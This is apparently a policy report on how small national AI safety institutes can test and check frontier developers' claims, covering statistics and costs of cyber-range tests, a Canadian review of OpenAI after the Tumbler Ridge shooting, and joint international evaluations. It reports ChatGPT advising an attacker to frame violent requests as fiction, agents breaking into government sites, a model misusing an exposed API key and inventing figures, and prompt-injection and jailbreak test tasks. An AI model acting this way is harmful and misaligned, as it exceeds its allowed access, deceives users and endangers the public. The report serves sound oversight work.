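The newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3 of 10, but ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer version was better at this test. The exact 95 percent confidence interval, which is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result, is about 26 to 88 percent for the newer version and about 7 to 65 percent for the earlier one.

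Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, compares the two results. Together, the two versions succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, every set of nine attempts would be equally likely to be the successful ones. There are 167,960 such sets, and in 31,060 of them (18.5 percent) the earlier version has three successes or fewer. Including equally uneven results in the other direction doubles this, so p is about 0.37. Two equally capable versions would therefore produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

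With ten attempts each, the first version having succeeded three times, the second would need nine successes to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the true rates really were 30 and 60 percent, an institute using this test would detect the difference only about 12 percent of the time. To detect it 80 percent of the time, the usual approximation gives this number of attempts per version:

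n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / 0.3² ≈ 42

Here 0.45 is the average of the two rates and 0.3 is the gap between them. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent false alarm rate, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detection. Fisher's test is stricter and would need closer to 50.

The newer Mythos Preview was probably better than the earlier version, since it also finished UK AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so the completions alone do not establish that the newer Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Ten attempts can reveal a larger difference, such as the one between Kimi K3, which finished once in ten, and the best closed model, which finished seven times (p ≈ 0.02).

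The number of attempts an institute needs depends on the claim. If the developer claims only that its model can finish the attack, one genuine success is enough. If it claims that the new model is twice as dangerous as the old one, or no more dangerous than a competitor's, the institute needs dozens of attempts with each model.

### What this would cost a team of 30

Suppose ten of an institute's 30 staff test models full-time, each working 220 days a year. At $350,000 per person per year, the Institute for Progress's figure for the US, a working day costs about $1,600. Suppose also that another government lends the institute a network like The Last Ones, and each run costs $425. The staff times in the table are assumptions too, and a team doing this for the first time could easily need twice as long.

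| Step | Skills | Staff days | Model costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain access and confirm the version | Negotiation, engineering | 5 | — |
| Set up the borrowed network | Network engineering | 20 | — |
| Elicit | Experience with frontier models | 20 | $4,250 for 10 trial runs |
| Run 42 attempts | Engineering, containment | 5 | $17,850 |
| Grade, at half a day per attempt | Cybersecurity | 21 | — |
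| Compare and report | Statistics, writing | 10 | — |
| Total | | 81 | $22,100 |

The 81 days would cost about $129,000, nearly six times the model costs. Testing a second version to the same standard would add $17,850 in model costs and perhaps only 36 days, because the network would already be running and the engineers could reuse much of their set-up. The whole comparison would cost about $226,000, excluding servers, and take about a twentieth of the ten testers' year.

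At the ceiling of $12,500 per run, the model costs for both versions would instead be nearly $1.2 million, more than a third of the C$4.6 million a year that the original Canadian grant leaves for the office and the government's own projects. Building the network from scratch would be expensive at any token price, because four specialists working for six months would cost $700,000 and take a fifth of the testers' time for the year.

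Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Three people would need 27 working days to do the 81 days of work on one version, and by then the model might have been on sale for weeks. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before its weights were due to be released. They managed this partly by running only selected tests and calling the result preliminary.

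A small institute could come close to that speed if it prepared in advance. If the network were already running and the institute made ten attempts instead of 42, the work might take about 41 person-days, or a little over eight working days for five people. But those five would have to stop all other work, and someone would have to maintain the network between releases, when ministers might question the need for it.

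### When the model fails

Failed attempts are much weaker evidence than successful ones. If a model fails all ten attempts, the exact 95 percent interval for its true success rate extends up to 31 percent. Lowering that limit to 5 percent takes 72 failures in a row. Even a 5 percent success rate may be enough for a patient criminal, who would have about a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts.

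However, the interval accounts only for bad luck and assumes that the evaluators gave the model a fair chance. Every model that UK AISI tested on The Last Ones needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens. If an institute ran the test 72 times with a limit of 20 million tokens and saw 72 failures, the result would mostly show that the institute had stopped too early, rather than that the success rate is below 5 percent.

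The Cooling Tower test, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, shows how easily people could misread a failure. Mythos Preview did not finish it in April because it got stuck on the ordinary office systems that come before the equipment. UK AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A minister who had read only the score might have reassured a power company, but a newer version of the model finished the test a month later.

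Poor elicitation is a particular problem for an institute that checks a developer's reassurances. If a company reports that its model cannot carry out a long attack, and the institute tries for a week to make it do so and also fails, both teams may have used too few tokens or the same poor tools. The institute's engineers also probably know the model less well than the company's do, so their failure adds little independent support for the company's claim.

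UK AISI made no special effort to improve the performance of the open-weight models in its July comparison, and said the results probably underestimated them slightly. A smaller institute should be at least as cautious about its own results. It can run some attempts with a budget of 50 million tokens and others with 100 million, and report whether the model got further with the larger budget. If it did, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

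### Specialists and clearances

Tests of whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons are usually harder to grade than tests of cyberattacks. In a cyberattack test, the simulated network records whether the model reached the next machine, but no computer can safely confirm that a procedure for making a nerve agent would work. A chemist has to judge the procedure, and a single wrong temperature may make an otherwise impressive answer useless. A grader without that training could pass a fluent answer that is wrong, or fail a correct one that looks odd.

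An evaluator may also want to know whether the model helps people more than an internet search does. This requires an uplift study, in which one group works with the model and another works without it. The institute has to recruit suitable participants, give them a safe substitute for the dangerous task and supervise them. The Network's guide concentrates on automated tests, because new evaluators are likely to start with those, and leaves out uplift studies and tests that need expert judgement.

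Many of these tests also involve secrets. A question set about weapons may contain correct answers, so the institute can share it only with carefully vetted people who need it for their work. *AI Safety Institutes* adds that some national security evaluations may be open only to government bodies authorized to handle sensitive information. Cyber tests raise the same issue if they use unpublished attack methods or flaws.

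Security clearances are a particular difficulty for institutes that rely on secondees and part-time academics, each of whom may need one before seeing the test questions. A small team also struggles to cover all the subjects. If an institute with ten testers kept two specialists each for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, it would have four people left for everything else. With only one specialist in each field, nobody could check that person's grading. Borrowing a chemist from a defence laboratory may work better than hiring one, provided the laboratory can release them when a new model arrives.

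### What a small team can check at a desk

An official can check much of a developer's disclosure without access to the model. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is a useful checklist of what evaluators should report: the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the result's uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest.

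For the claim about an attack that would take a human expert more than ten hours, the summary of Anthropic's card does not give the number of attempts, the token budget or the source of the time estimate. UK AISI's estimate for its own simulated network is 20 hours, so the official should not assume that the two descriptions refer to the same test. The number of attempts is the most important missing detail, because a model that succeeded once in fifty attempts and one that succeeded every time would both have completed the attack.

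A comparison also needs a baseline. If a developer reports that a new model solves 60 percent of a set of tasks, the official should look for the older model's score on the same tasks with the same token budget. Without that score, the official can't tell whether the improvement came from using, say, ten times as many tokens. Estimates of how long the tasks take humans need similar scrutiny, since one expert's guess is much weaker evidence than timings of several people who completed the task.

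With a free statistics calculator, an official can easily check whether a developer's test had enough questions to support its claim. In the Canadian institute's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95 percent interval of 74 to 89 percent. Another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Telling true rates of 83 and 87 percent apart with 80 percent power would take about 1,250 questions per model if each model answered a separate set. Fewer would be enough if both models answered the same questions and the developer published the individual results, because the official could then compare the models using only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong.

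The official can also check whether the parts of a disclosure agree. According to hugobowne, testers removed the two most useful bugs from one exploit test in the Mythos Preview card. The model's overall success rate was still 85.2 percent, but its rate of full code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the target, fell to 4.4 percent. The rates differ because the overall rate also counts lesser successes. A reader who saw only the overall rate would probably overestimate how many different flaws the model could fully exploit.

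An official can also check a system card against the developer's own safety framework. Suppose the developer has promised in its framework to tighten security once a model can attack a corporate network without help, and the system card reports a 5 percent success rate with 2 million tokens per attempt. The official can ask whether the developer tried more tokens per attempt before deciding the model was below the threshold. If the framework also covers biological weapons and the card reports only scores on multiple-choice biology questions, the official can ask how the developer got from those scores to its conclusion about weapons.

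Independent sources also help in checking a claim. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence on Anthropic's claims, including the objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. A small institute could do similar work for its ministers in their own language. On the assumptions above, two people working for three days would cost about $10,000, less than a tenth of the price of testing one version.

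This kind of check cannot detect a false number that a developer reports consistently, or a bad test that it ran in good faith and described well. But it can lead to precise questions for the developer. For example, if a system card gives a success rate without a token budget, the developer should be able to supply the budget in a single email, because its engineers had to set one before running the test.

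## What have developers told smaller governments, and what was done with it?

The best-documented case of a government asking a smaller institute to work on what a developer has told it comes from Canada. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier because of violent conversations, but it had not told the police. Canada's ministers demanded an explanation, and in March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would ask the Canadian institute to help.

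### OpenAI's letter

The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the ban. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the newspaper reported that an automated review had flagged the messages and that OpenAI employees had discussed alerting Canadian police. Solomon then summoned the company's executives to Ottawa on 24 February. He left the meeting disappointed and said that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake".

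Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Solomon. She said an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and human reviewers had then examined it. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for contacting the police. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company would refer the account to the police.

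O'Leary also disclosed that the attacker had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave the account to the police. She promised to detect returning users better and to give Canadian police direct points of contact, among other steps. Her letter set no deadlines and did not mention the Canadian institute. Solomon replied that he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying out the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

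A reviewer working only from the letter would have found several gaps. O'Leary described the steps from detection to ban, but not the conversations or the exact wording of the criteria. She did not say how many accounts the reviewers examine or refer. She also left it unclear whether OpenAI's systems had ever flagged the second account for violent content.

The letter's most reassuring claim is that OpenAI would now refer the account, but the people who reached that conclusion already knew what the attacker had done. An outsider could test the claim more fairly by removing the identifying details from the June 2025 file, mixing it with 100 other flagged files, and giving them all to reviewers who did not recognise the case. If the reviewers referred that file and five others, the claim would look strong. If they also referred 60 others, the attacker's account would have been referred mainly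 because the new criteria send most flagged cases to the police. There is no public sign that anyone has run such a test.

### What the minister asked the institute to do

Solomon spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by video on 4 March. In a statement afterwards, quoted in Ernst's *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, he said he would ask the institute to "examine OpenAI's model" and advise his office. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* instead described the institute's task as examining a report that OpenAI had promised to write about its new systems for identifying high-risk and returning offenders. By April, Solomon was talking about the company's "protocols".

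The model generates ChatGPT's replies, the detection systems flag worrying conversations, and staff follow the protocols to decide what to do about them. Even if the institute had found that ChatGPT nearly always refuses to help plan an attack, it would not have known why the reviewers did not call the police.

The accounts of OpenAI's promises also differed. Solomon said Altman had confirmed that the company was applying its new standards to cases it had previously flagged, but an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit. According to CBC News' *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026), Solomon said Altman had agreed to let Canadian experts into the company's safety office. In the minister's written statement, however, OpenAI committed only to assess how it might include Canadian experts in privacy, mental health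 and law enforcement when it reviews high-risk cases.

On 10 April Solomon told his party's convention that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report. He promised, "We will get accountability", according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). On 30 April he said the institute was still working on "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", and indicated that this included negotiations over sensitive information about algorithms, Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* reported.

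The institute therefore had less on 30 April than Solomon's earlier statement suggested. OpenAI may have agreed to give access but not yet given it, or the institute may have had the written rules for staff but not the details of the automated detection system. The government evidently still lacked the most important part, since Solomon said on the same day that it did not "understand what's in the black box of their enforcement threshold".

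He also said that the government had to see OpenAI's information before it could regulate. OpenAI was still negotiating over that information, which gave it some influence over when it would be regulated.

### What became of the report

Neither the institute nor the minister seems to have published the report, if it was finished. In mid-September, when an interviewer asked Solomon about the risks of AI, he pointed to the institute and the government's work so far. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) covered his answer and mentioned the institute's new C$50 million, but not the review of OpenAI.

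On 24 September the American magazine Mother Jones published the first detailed account of the contents of the two ChatGPT accounts. Reporter Mark Follman had read "significant portions" of the conversations, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. Follman found that the attacker had used the second account to tell ChatGPT about the ban on the first. The chatbot explained the ban and advised the attacker to present violent content as fictional or hypothetical. ChatGPT sometimes refused requests after that, but the attacker got round the refusals by repeating or slightly rewording the requests.

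Solomon said the article raised serious questions about how OpenAI had identified and responded to warning signs. He had not known the specific content of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT until the magazine article, according to ABC Color's *Canadá cuestiona a OpenAI sobre chats de autora de la matanza* (2026). He learned of it more than six months after he announced the institute's task.

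The institute had probably never seen the conversations either. As of March, OpenAI had not shared them with the government, according to BetaKit, and nothing suggests that it did later. However, the company had given the second account to law enforcement in February, so the Canadian police presumably had some of the conversations while the minister and his technical advisers did not. The police may have had good reason not to share evidence from an open investigation, but it meant that the institute was studying OpenAI's rules without seeing the case in which they had failed.

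### How far the review got

On the public evidence, the institute read at least some of what OpenAI disclosed and began to question it.

| Level of use | What it would involve here | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Explaining OpenAI's letter and protocols to the minister | The minister said in April that the institute had protocols |
| Questioning | Asking about gaps and getting answers | The institute was negotiating over what it would receive |
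| Rerunning | Applying OpenAI's criteria to the conversations its reviewers saw | None |
| Independent testing | Trying to get dangerous requests past ChatGPT's refusals | None |

Some testing was possible without help from OpenAI. In perhaps a week, two people could have written 200 violent requests, each in a plain and a hypothetical version, and compared how often ChatGPT refused each version. If ChatGPT had refused 180 of the plain requests but only 90 of the hypothetical ones, the minister would have had good evidence in March of a weakness that he read about in September.

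A good result from such a test in March would not show how the model behaved in the summer of 2025, because OpenAI may have changed it since then. If the company banned the testers' accounts, they would learn something about its detection system, but not whether a person had read their messages or considered calling the police.

### Are model testers the right people to judge police referrals?

The MP Leslie Church told a parliamentary committee that the institute's role was to examine the risks of advanced AI systems and help develop tools and guidelines to manage them, according to openparliament.ca. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada said the institute's research priorities for 2025–26 included studying how AI systems "interact with the real world". An attacker's conversations with a chatbot arguably fit that description, but a company's rules for contacting the police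 are further from the institute's usual work.

They are also where the failure in June 2025 seems to have occurred. Solomon noted that OpenAI's technology had flagged the account and that human assessors had decided against a police report. The culture minister, Marc Miller, called it "fundamentally a human error", Narcity reported. The later conversations were partly a failure of the model, since ChatGPT gave advice on avoiding its own safeguards. Evaluators are well placed to study that.

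Evaluators could also help measure errors. Suppose that ten million people in Canada use ChatGPT and ten of them are planning an attack. An automated system that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users, would flag about 10,000 people, fewer than one in a thousand of whom would be planning an attack. The accuracy of reports to the police would then depend almost entirely on human reviewers. If they wrongly referred 1 percent of the harmless users who were flagged, the police would get about 100 false reports. An evaluator would know to ask OpenAI for these rates, and would notice if the company gave only the number of attackers it had caught.

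An evaluator could also design an audit of past decisions. If the institute read a random sample of 300 cases that OpenAI had closed without referring them to the police, and found none that should have been referred, it could be about 95 percent confident that OpenAI had wrongly closed less than 1 percent of such cases. At half an hour per case, this would take one person four weeks. Having a second person read every case would double the time, which even a small institute could manage. Access would be a greater obstacle, because OpenAI would have to hand over private conversations, and Canadian privacy law might restrict what the institute could do with them.

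The people who read the cases would need to know which kinds of talk tend to come before violence. A psychologist who assesses threats for the police knows this, but an engineer who tests hacking agents probably does not. OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to refine its criteria, and the institute would have to borrow similar people.

Even with measured error rates, ministers and parliament would have to decide how many harmless users the police should investigate to prevent one attack. An institute can only tell them the probable harms of each reporting threshold. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warned that mandatory reporting at a lower threshold could harm privacy, and compared it to asking Google to monitor emails. The sociologist Mike Zajko had similar concerns about requiring companies to share what they know with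 the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, took nearly the opposite view, arguing that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", according to Osman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*.

### What bodies with legal powers got from OpenAI

The Canadian institute could only ask OpenAI for information, while privacy regulators had used legal powers to investigate the company. The federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts began their investigation in May 2023 and published their findings on 6 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings And Guidance On OpenAI Privacy Compliance*. They concluded that OpenAI had broken privacy law by collecting large amounts of personal information to train its early models without adequate safeguards or valid consent.

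The outcome was much more definite than that of the institute's review. OpenAI agreed to add a new privacy notice to ChatGPT within three months. According to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*, it had six months to make other changes, such as better data export tools for users, and to confirm to the commissioners that it had protected retired training data from further use. The findings are public, and the commissioners can check whether OpenAI met the deadlines.

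But the investigation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took three years, and OpenAI had retired the offending models by the time the regulators published. A developer may replace a frontier model after only a few months, so an institute that worked at this pace would mostly report on models that few people still used. The commissioner also described OpenAI as open and responsive, so it is hard to know how much of its cooperation came from the regulators' powers.

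The courts and the coroner may still learn more about Tumbler Ridge. British Columbia's chief coroner has announced an inquest that will consider the role of AI (Global News, *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting*, 2026). By late September, victims, relatives and others had filed 37 lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in California, and British Columbia had brought its own, ABC Color reported. OpenAI has asked the California courts to dismiss those cases and argues that British Columbia is the better place to hear them. If the cases go ahead, judges could order OpenAI to produce documents that it never gave the institute. The institute could then read any that became public, though perhaps years later.

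Taylor Owen, a technology policy expert at McGill University who advises the government on online safety, objected to using the threat of regulation to make companies regulate themselves. Regulation is needed "to ensure compliance, not to incentivize it", he told Osman. The institute's review partly supports his argument. The ministers' threats produced a letter and a call with Altman within three weeks of the Journal's report, but the details the institute wanted were still under negotiation at the end of April.

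### Agents on government websites

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and gained unauthorised access to files. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. The breach was the first known case of an AI agent hacking into a government website, according to LBC's *Rogue AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website*. OpenAI later apologised.

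Canada heard about a similar problem from Transluce rather than from the developer. Transluce, an American research organisation that later became one of OpenAI's private evaluators, told the Canadian government that AI agents seemed to have attacked the Library and Archives Canada website on 28 May and 9 June. The evidence came from Arquivo.pt, Portugal's national web archive, which had captured 899 requests to the Canadian site's search service. Some looked like simple hacking attempts, which apparently failed.

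Transluce noted that the tactics resembled those of agents it had attributed to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company. OpenAI said it knew of reports that its models had tried to reach "publicly available information" on Canadian government websites. Its statement described what the agents sought but not how they tried to get it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security found no sign that anyone had compromised government systems, and OpenAI gave an initial briefing to the officials reviewing the matter.

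LBC did not mention the Canadian institute. The institute's staff may have been among the officials OpenAI briefed, but the public response came from the cyber centre. It is also unclear whether the Australian institute had any part in the response to the Medicare breach. The direct contact OpenAI had promised Canada in February would not necessarily have helped, because it was for telling the police about users who might commit violence. An employee who found an agent probing a government website might not think to call the police in Ottawa.

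A cyber security agency should lead the immediate response and find out what the agent accessed, whether it copied anything and how to close the security gap. An AI safety institute could study why the agent did it and whether it would do so again. For the Canadian case, the institute's engineers could build a copy of the archive's search page on an isolated network, give an agent an ordinary research task, and block the normal route to the answer. They could then count how often the agent gave up and how often it tried to break in.

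That experiment would cost far less than the long network attacks in UK AISI's tests, since it needs only one imitation website and fairly short runs. Its main weakness is that the institute might test the wrong model. The agents that reached the Canadian site may have run on a version that OpenAI had not released, or with instructions that only OpenAI has. The institute would therefore need the agents' original task, settings and logs, which OpenAI could provide far more easily than an unreleased model.

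### Singapore's request for immediate transparency

On 13 October K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that his country and many others had asked the big technology companies, "when some things happen, can we have full transparency immediately?" CNA reported his remarks alongside Singapore's memorandum with Anthropic, which covers incident response. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI backed the call for transparency. It is unclear whether Singapore's institute would receive the companies' reports or what it would be expected to do with them.

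OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach for at least six weeks after it happened. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government, depending on when in August it found out. A promise to report immediately would have removed only the second delay. Shortening the first would require developers to monitor their agents better or website owners to recognise agents in their own traffic.

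Companies also can't easily provide "full" transparency on the first day. A company that has just found a breach may know which site its agent entered but not why, and its early account may well be wrong. Governments might do better to ask for a short warning within a day or two and a technical report some weeks later. The owner of the affected system needs the warning, but an institute's staff can't learn much from a message that only confirms a breach. They need the later report, with the agent's task and a log of its actions.

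Public reports can be useful too. In September OpenAI committed to publishing accounts of its models' misbehaviour sooner, even before it had fully fixed the problem, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI described six incidents from the previous six months. In one, which OpenAI discovered on 25 May, a model looking up earnings in a Californian county found an exposed API key (a password for software) and used it without permission. It still could not find the figures, so it made some up and presented them as real.

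A small institute could turn that account into a test. Its engineers could leave a fake key on a simulated website, ask agents from several developers to find a figure the site doesn't contain, and record which agents use the key and which invent an answer. They would not need confidential information or OpenAI's permission. Institutes in Seoul and Singapore could also read a published report like this one as soon as those in London and Washington could. But OpenAI chooses which incidents to publish, and almost four months passed before the public heard about this one.

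### Who receives disclosures by law

South Korea's institute has the clearest legal connection to disclosures. Under the country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must assess and reduce the risks and send the results to the science minister. The act also makes supporting this safety work one of the institute's tasks, so the institute can help the ministry understand the results. Its staff have tested dozens of models and should be able to recognize a weak risk assessment. But developers' duty to report does not include giving access to their models, and the government decided not to impose fines for at least the first year.

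Japan mostly relies on cooperation. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. The act calls for companies to cooperate but sets no penalties, and it gives this work to the government as a whole, not specifically to the Japanese institute. Japan also championed a voluntary G7 reporting scheme in which developers answer questions about how they manage risks and the OECD publishes the answers. The institute can read the answers when they are published, but they describe a company's general practices rather than a particular incident.

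The EU's rules are much stronger, but they mainly help the AI Office. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers five days to make an initial report after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach. If Australia had had such a rule and it had covered the Medicare breach, the government would have been told by 5 September at the latest, and possibly in early August.

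France's institute does not receive these reports automatically because it is not a regulator. It could learn of an incident from the AI Office or from a French authority that received the report, but the act requires both to protect confidential information, including trade secrets. The French engineers best able to study an incident might therefore have to wait for the AI Office to ask for their help.

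## What do the smaller institutes get from larger partners?

Larger partners mainly give the smaller institutes test methods, free software and practice in using both. There is much less evidence that they share confidential results or developers' documents. Most of the help comes through the Network, which includes all the smaller institutes except India's.

### How the Network works

Members of the Network run joint tests, write guidance and meet about twice a year, supplying their own staff, software and computing power for each project. The Network's founding document, the Seoul Statement, suggested that members might share resources and "relevant information" or exchange evaluations, but CSIS noted before the first meeting that the statement set no specific goals or mechanisms. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the first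 meeting, held in November 2024, came with more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

The US institute's role soon shrank. It helped lead the first joint test in November 2024, contributed only to part of the analysis in the second, and took no part in the third. A week after the launch, Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether doubts about the US institute's future would hamper cooperation.

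In December 2025 the Network's members met in San Diego and changed its name and mandate to focus on the science of measurement and evaluation, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name omits "safety", which the US government had removed from its own institute's name six months earlier. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported that Britain became the coordinator.

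The US remains a member, and its technical work still influences the other members. The Network's first guide for evaluators, completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, builds on a NIST publication, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Three smaller institutes published papers on related questions. Canada's was its checklist of what evaluators should report, and Singapore's explained how to test a whole AI system, not just the model inside it. The French paper is probably the most useful for a small team. It advises evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then to start with light tests and run deeper ones only if those find something.

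### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot in November 2024, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls a "proof-of-concept". They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three benchmarks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these covered 14 languages and that the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The early exercises also showed that small changes in method could greatly alter a result.

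Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. Its multilingual part tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, and the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). An AI model graded the answers, and then people at the institutes graded them too.

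The human graders accepted an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English. Both models did worst on jailbreak prompts, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them handled only about half of these acceptably. Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which score, so a ministry cannot use the results to choose between Mistral and Google or to question either company.

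The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what kind of hair the test needs. The judge passed this answer, but the human grader failed it.

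The exercise had other weaknesses. The scores came from a single run per language, and most languages had few graders. Some prompts also no longer tested what they were meant to test in a new setting. The Canadian team noted that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test respect for copyright in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. The team translated only about 150 prompts into Cantonese, none of them jailbreaks, so the fairly good Cantonese results leave out the category in which the models did worst.

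The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking. In the Singaporean part, a closed model and a smaller open-weight one, both unnamed, attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents used imitation tools, so they could not do real damage.

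On average, the closed model passed about 46 percent of the tasks and the open-weight model about 23 percent. Some failures involved nothing dangerous, because graders also failed agents that refused a harmless task or could not carry it out. In English, about 30 percent of harmless tasks ended in a technical failure. With 156 tasks and one run, chance alone could move a score near 46 percent by about eight points either way, so small differences between languages mean little.

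Two AI judges disagreed with the human graders an average of about 23 and 28 percent of the time, and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, the judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

In the hacking part of a joint exercise, British, Australian and EU evaluators gave two open-weight models 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Faults in the test computers affected between 13 and 40 percent of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may be too low, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warned that stronger models might behave differently, and in 2026 they did. No model finished UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network with a budget below 30 million tokens. A small institute that had adopted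 the 2025 limit as a rule would have badly underestimated the stronger models.

Adan and colleagues found no later published joint test by October 2026, so the most recent one they found is older than all the models that alarmed ministers that year.

### Who ran the models?

Adan and colleagues also recorded what each member did in the exercises. The table covers the two 2025 exercises and omits the pilot, because the pilot report names only the three leaders.

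| Institute or government | Second exercise (February 2025) | Third exercise (July 2025) | Ran models in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Co-led; ran the multilingual tests; wrote the grading guide | Led and ran the fraud and leakage tests | Both |
| Japan | Co-led; helped translate; ran its own tests in Japanese | Checked the English grading; translated and graded in Japanese | Second only |
| Australia | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran hacking tests; suggested new measures | Both |
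| France | Supplied a hacking benchmark; graded in French | Added tasks; tested another model with a different judging prompt | Third only |
| South Korea | Translated hacking benchmarks; graded in Korean | Tested models of different sizes and settings | Third only |
| Canada | Translated and graded in Cantonese and Farsi | Translated and graded in Farsi; analysed records of the hacking tests | None recorded |

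Singapore is the only smaller country that helped lead all three exercises. Its institute grew out of a research centre that had received a S$50 million set-up grant in 2022, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, so it started with more resources than most. Australia ran models in both 2025 exercises before its government had announced an institute. It drew on researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A country's ability to take part evidently depends more on finding the right engineers than on having an institute.

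The South Korean and French work in the third exercise came closest to independent testing. South Korea ran one model at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and repeated the test five times at each. It found no significant difference in the model's behaviour. France ran the whole set of tasks on a model it hosted itself. It also rewrote the instructions to the AI judge, because the original ones had the judge identify the type of task, which the evaluators already knew. Reviewing a judge's instructions in this way is good preparation for questioning a system card, since many developers also use AI judges.

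Canada has more AI researchers than most of the other members, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in any exercise. They compare Canada with Kenya, which contributed ten new fraud tasks that Singapore ran and scored by its own rules. They argue that an institute can take part in a test without gaining authority over what the test covers or the means to repeat it. They rely on public reports, which may leave out some of the participants' work, and they accept that Canada may have chosen to specialise. Even so, two rounds of translating and grading would not have taught the Canadian institute how to get the best performance out of a model.

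In the three exercises, the institutes mostly tested public models on public benchmarks to improve their methods. This was a reasonable aim for a new group, but none of the exercises was set up to check a developer's claim, so the smaller members were left without evidence they could use to dispute a system card.

### Agreements between two governments

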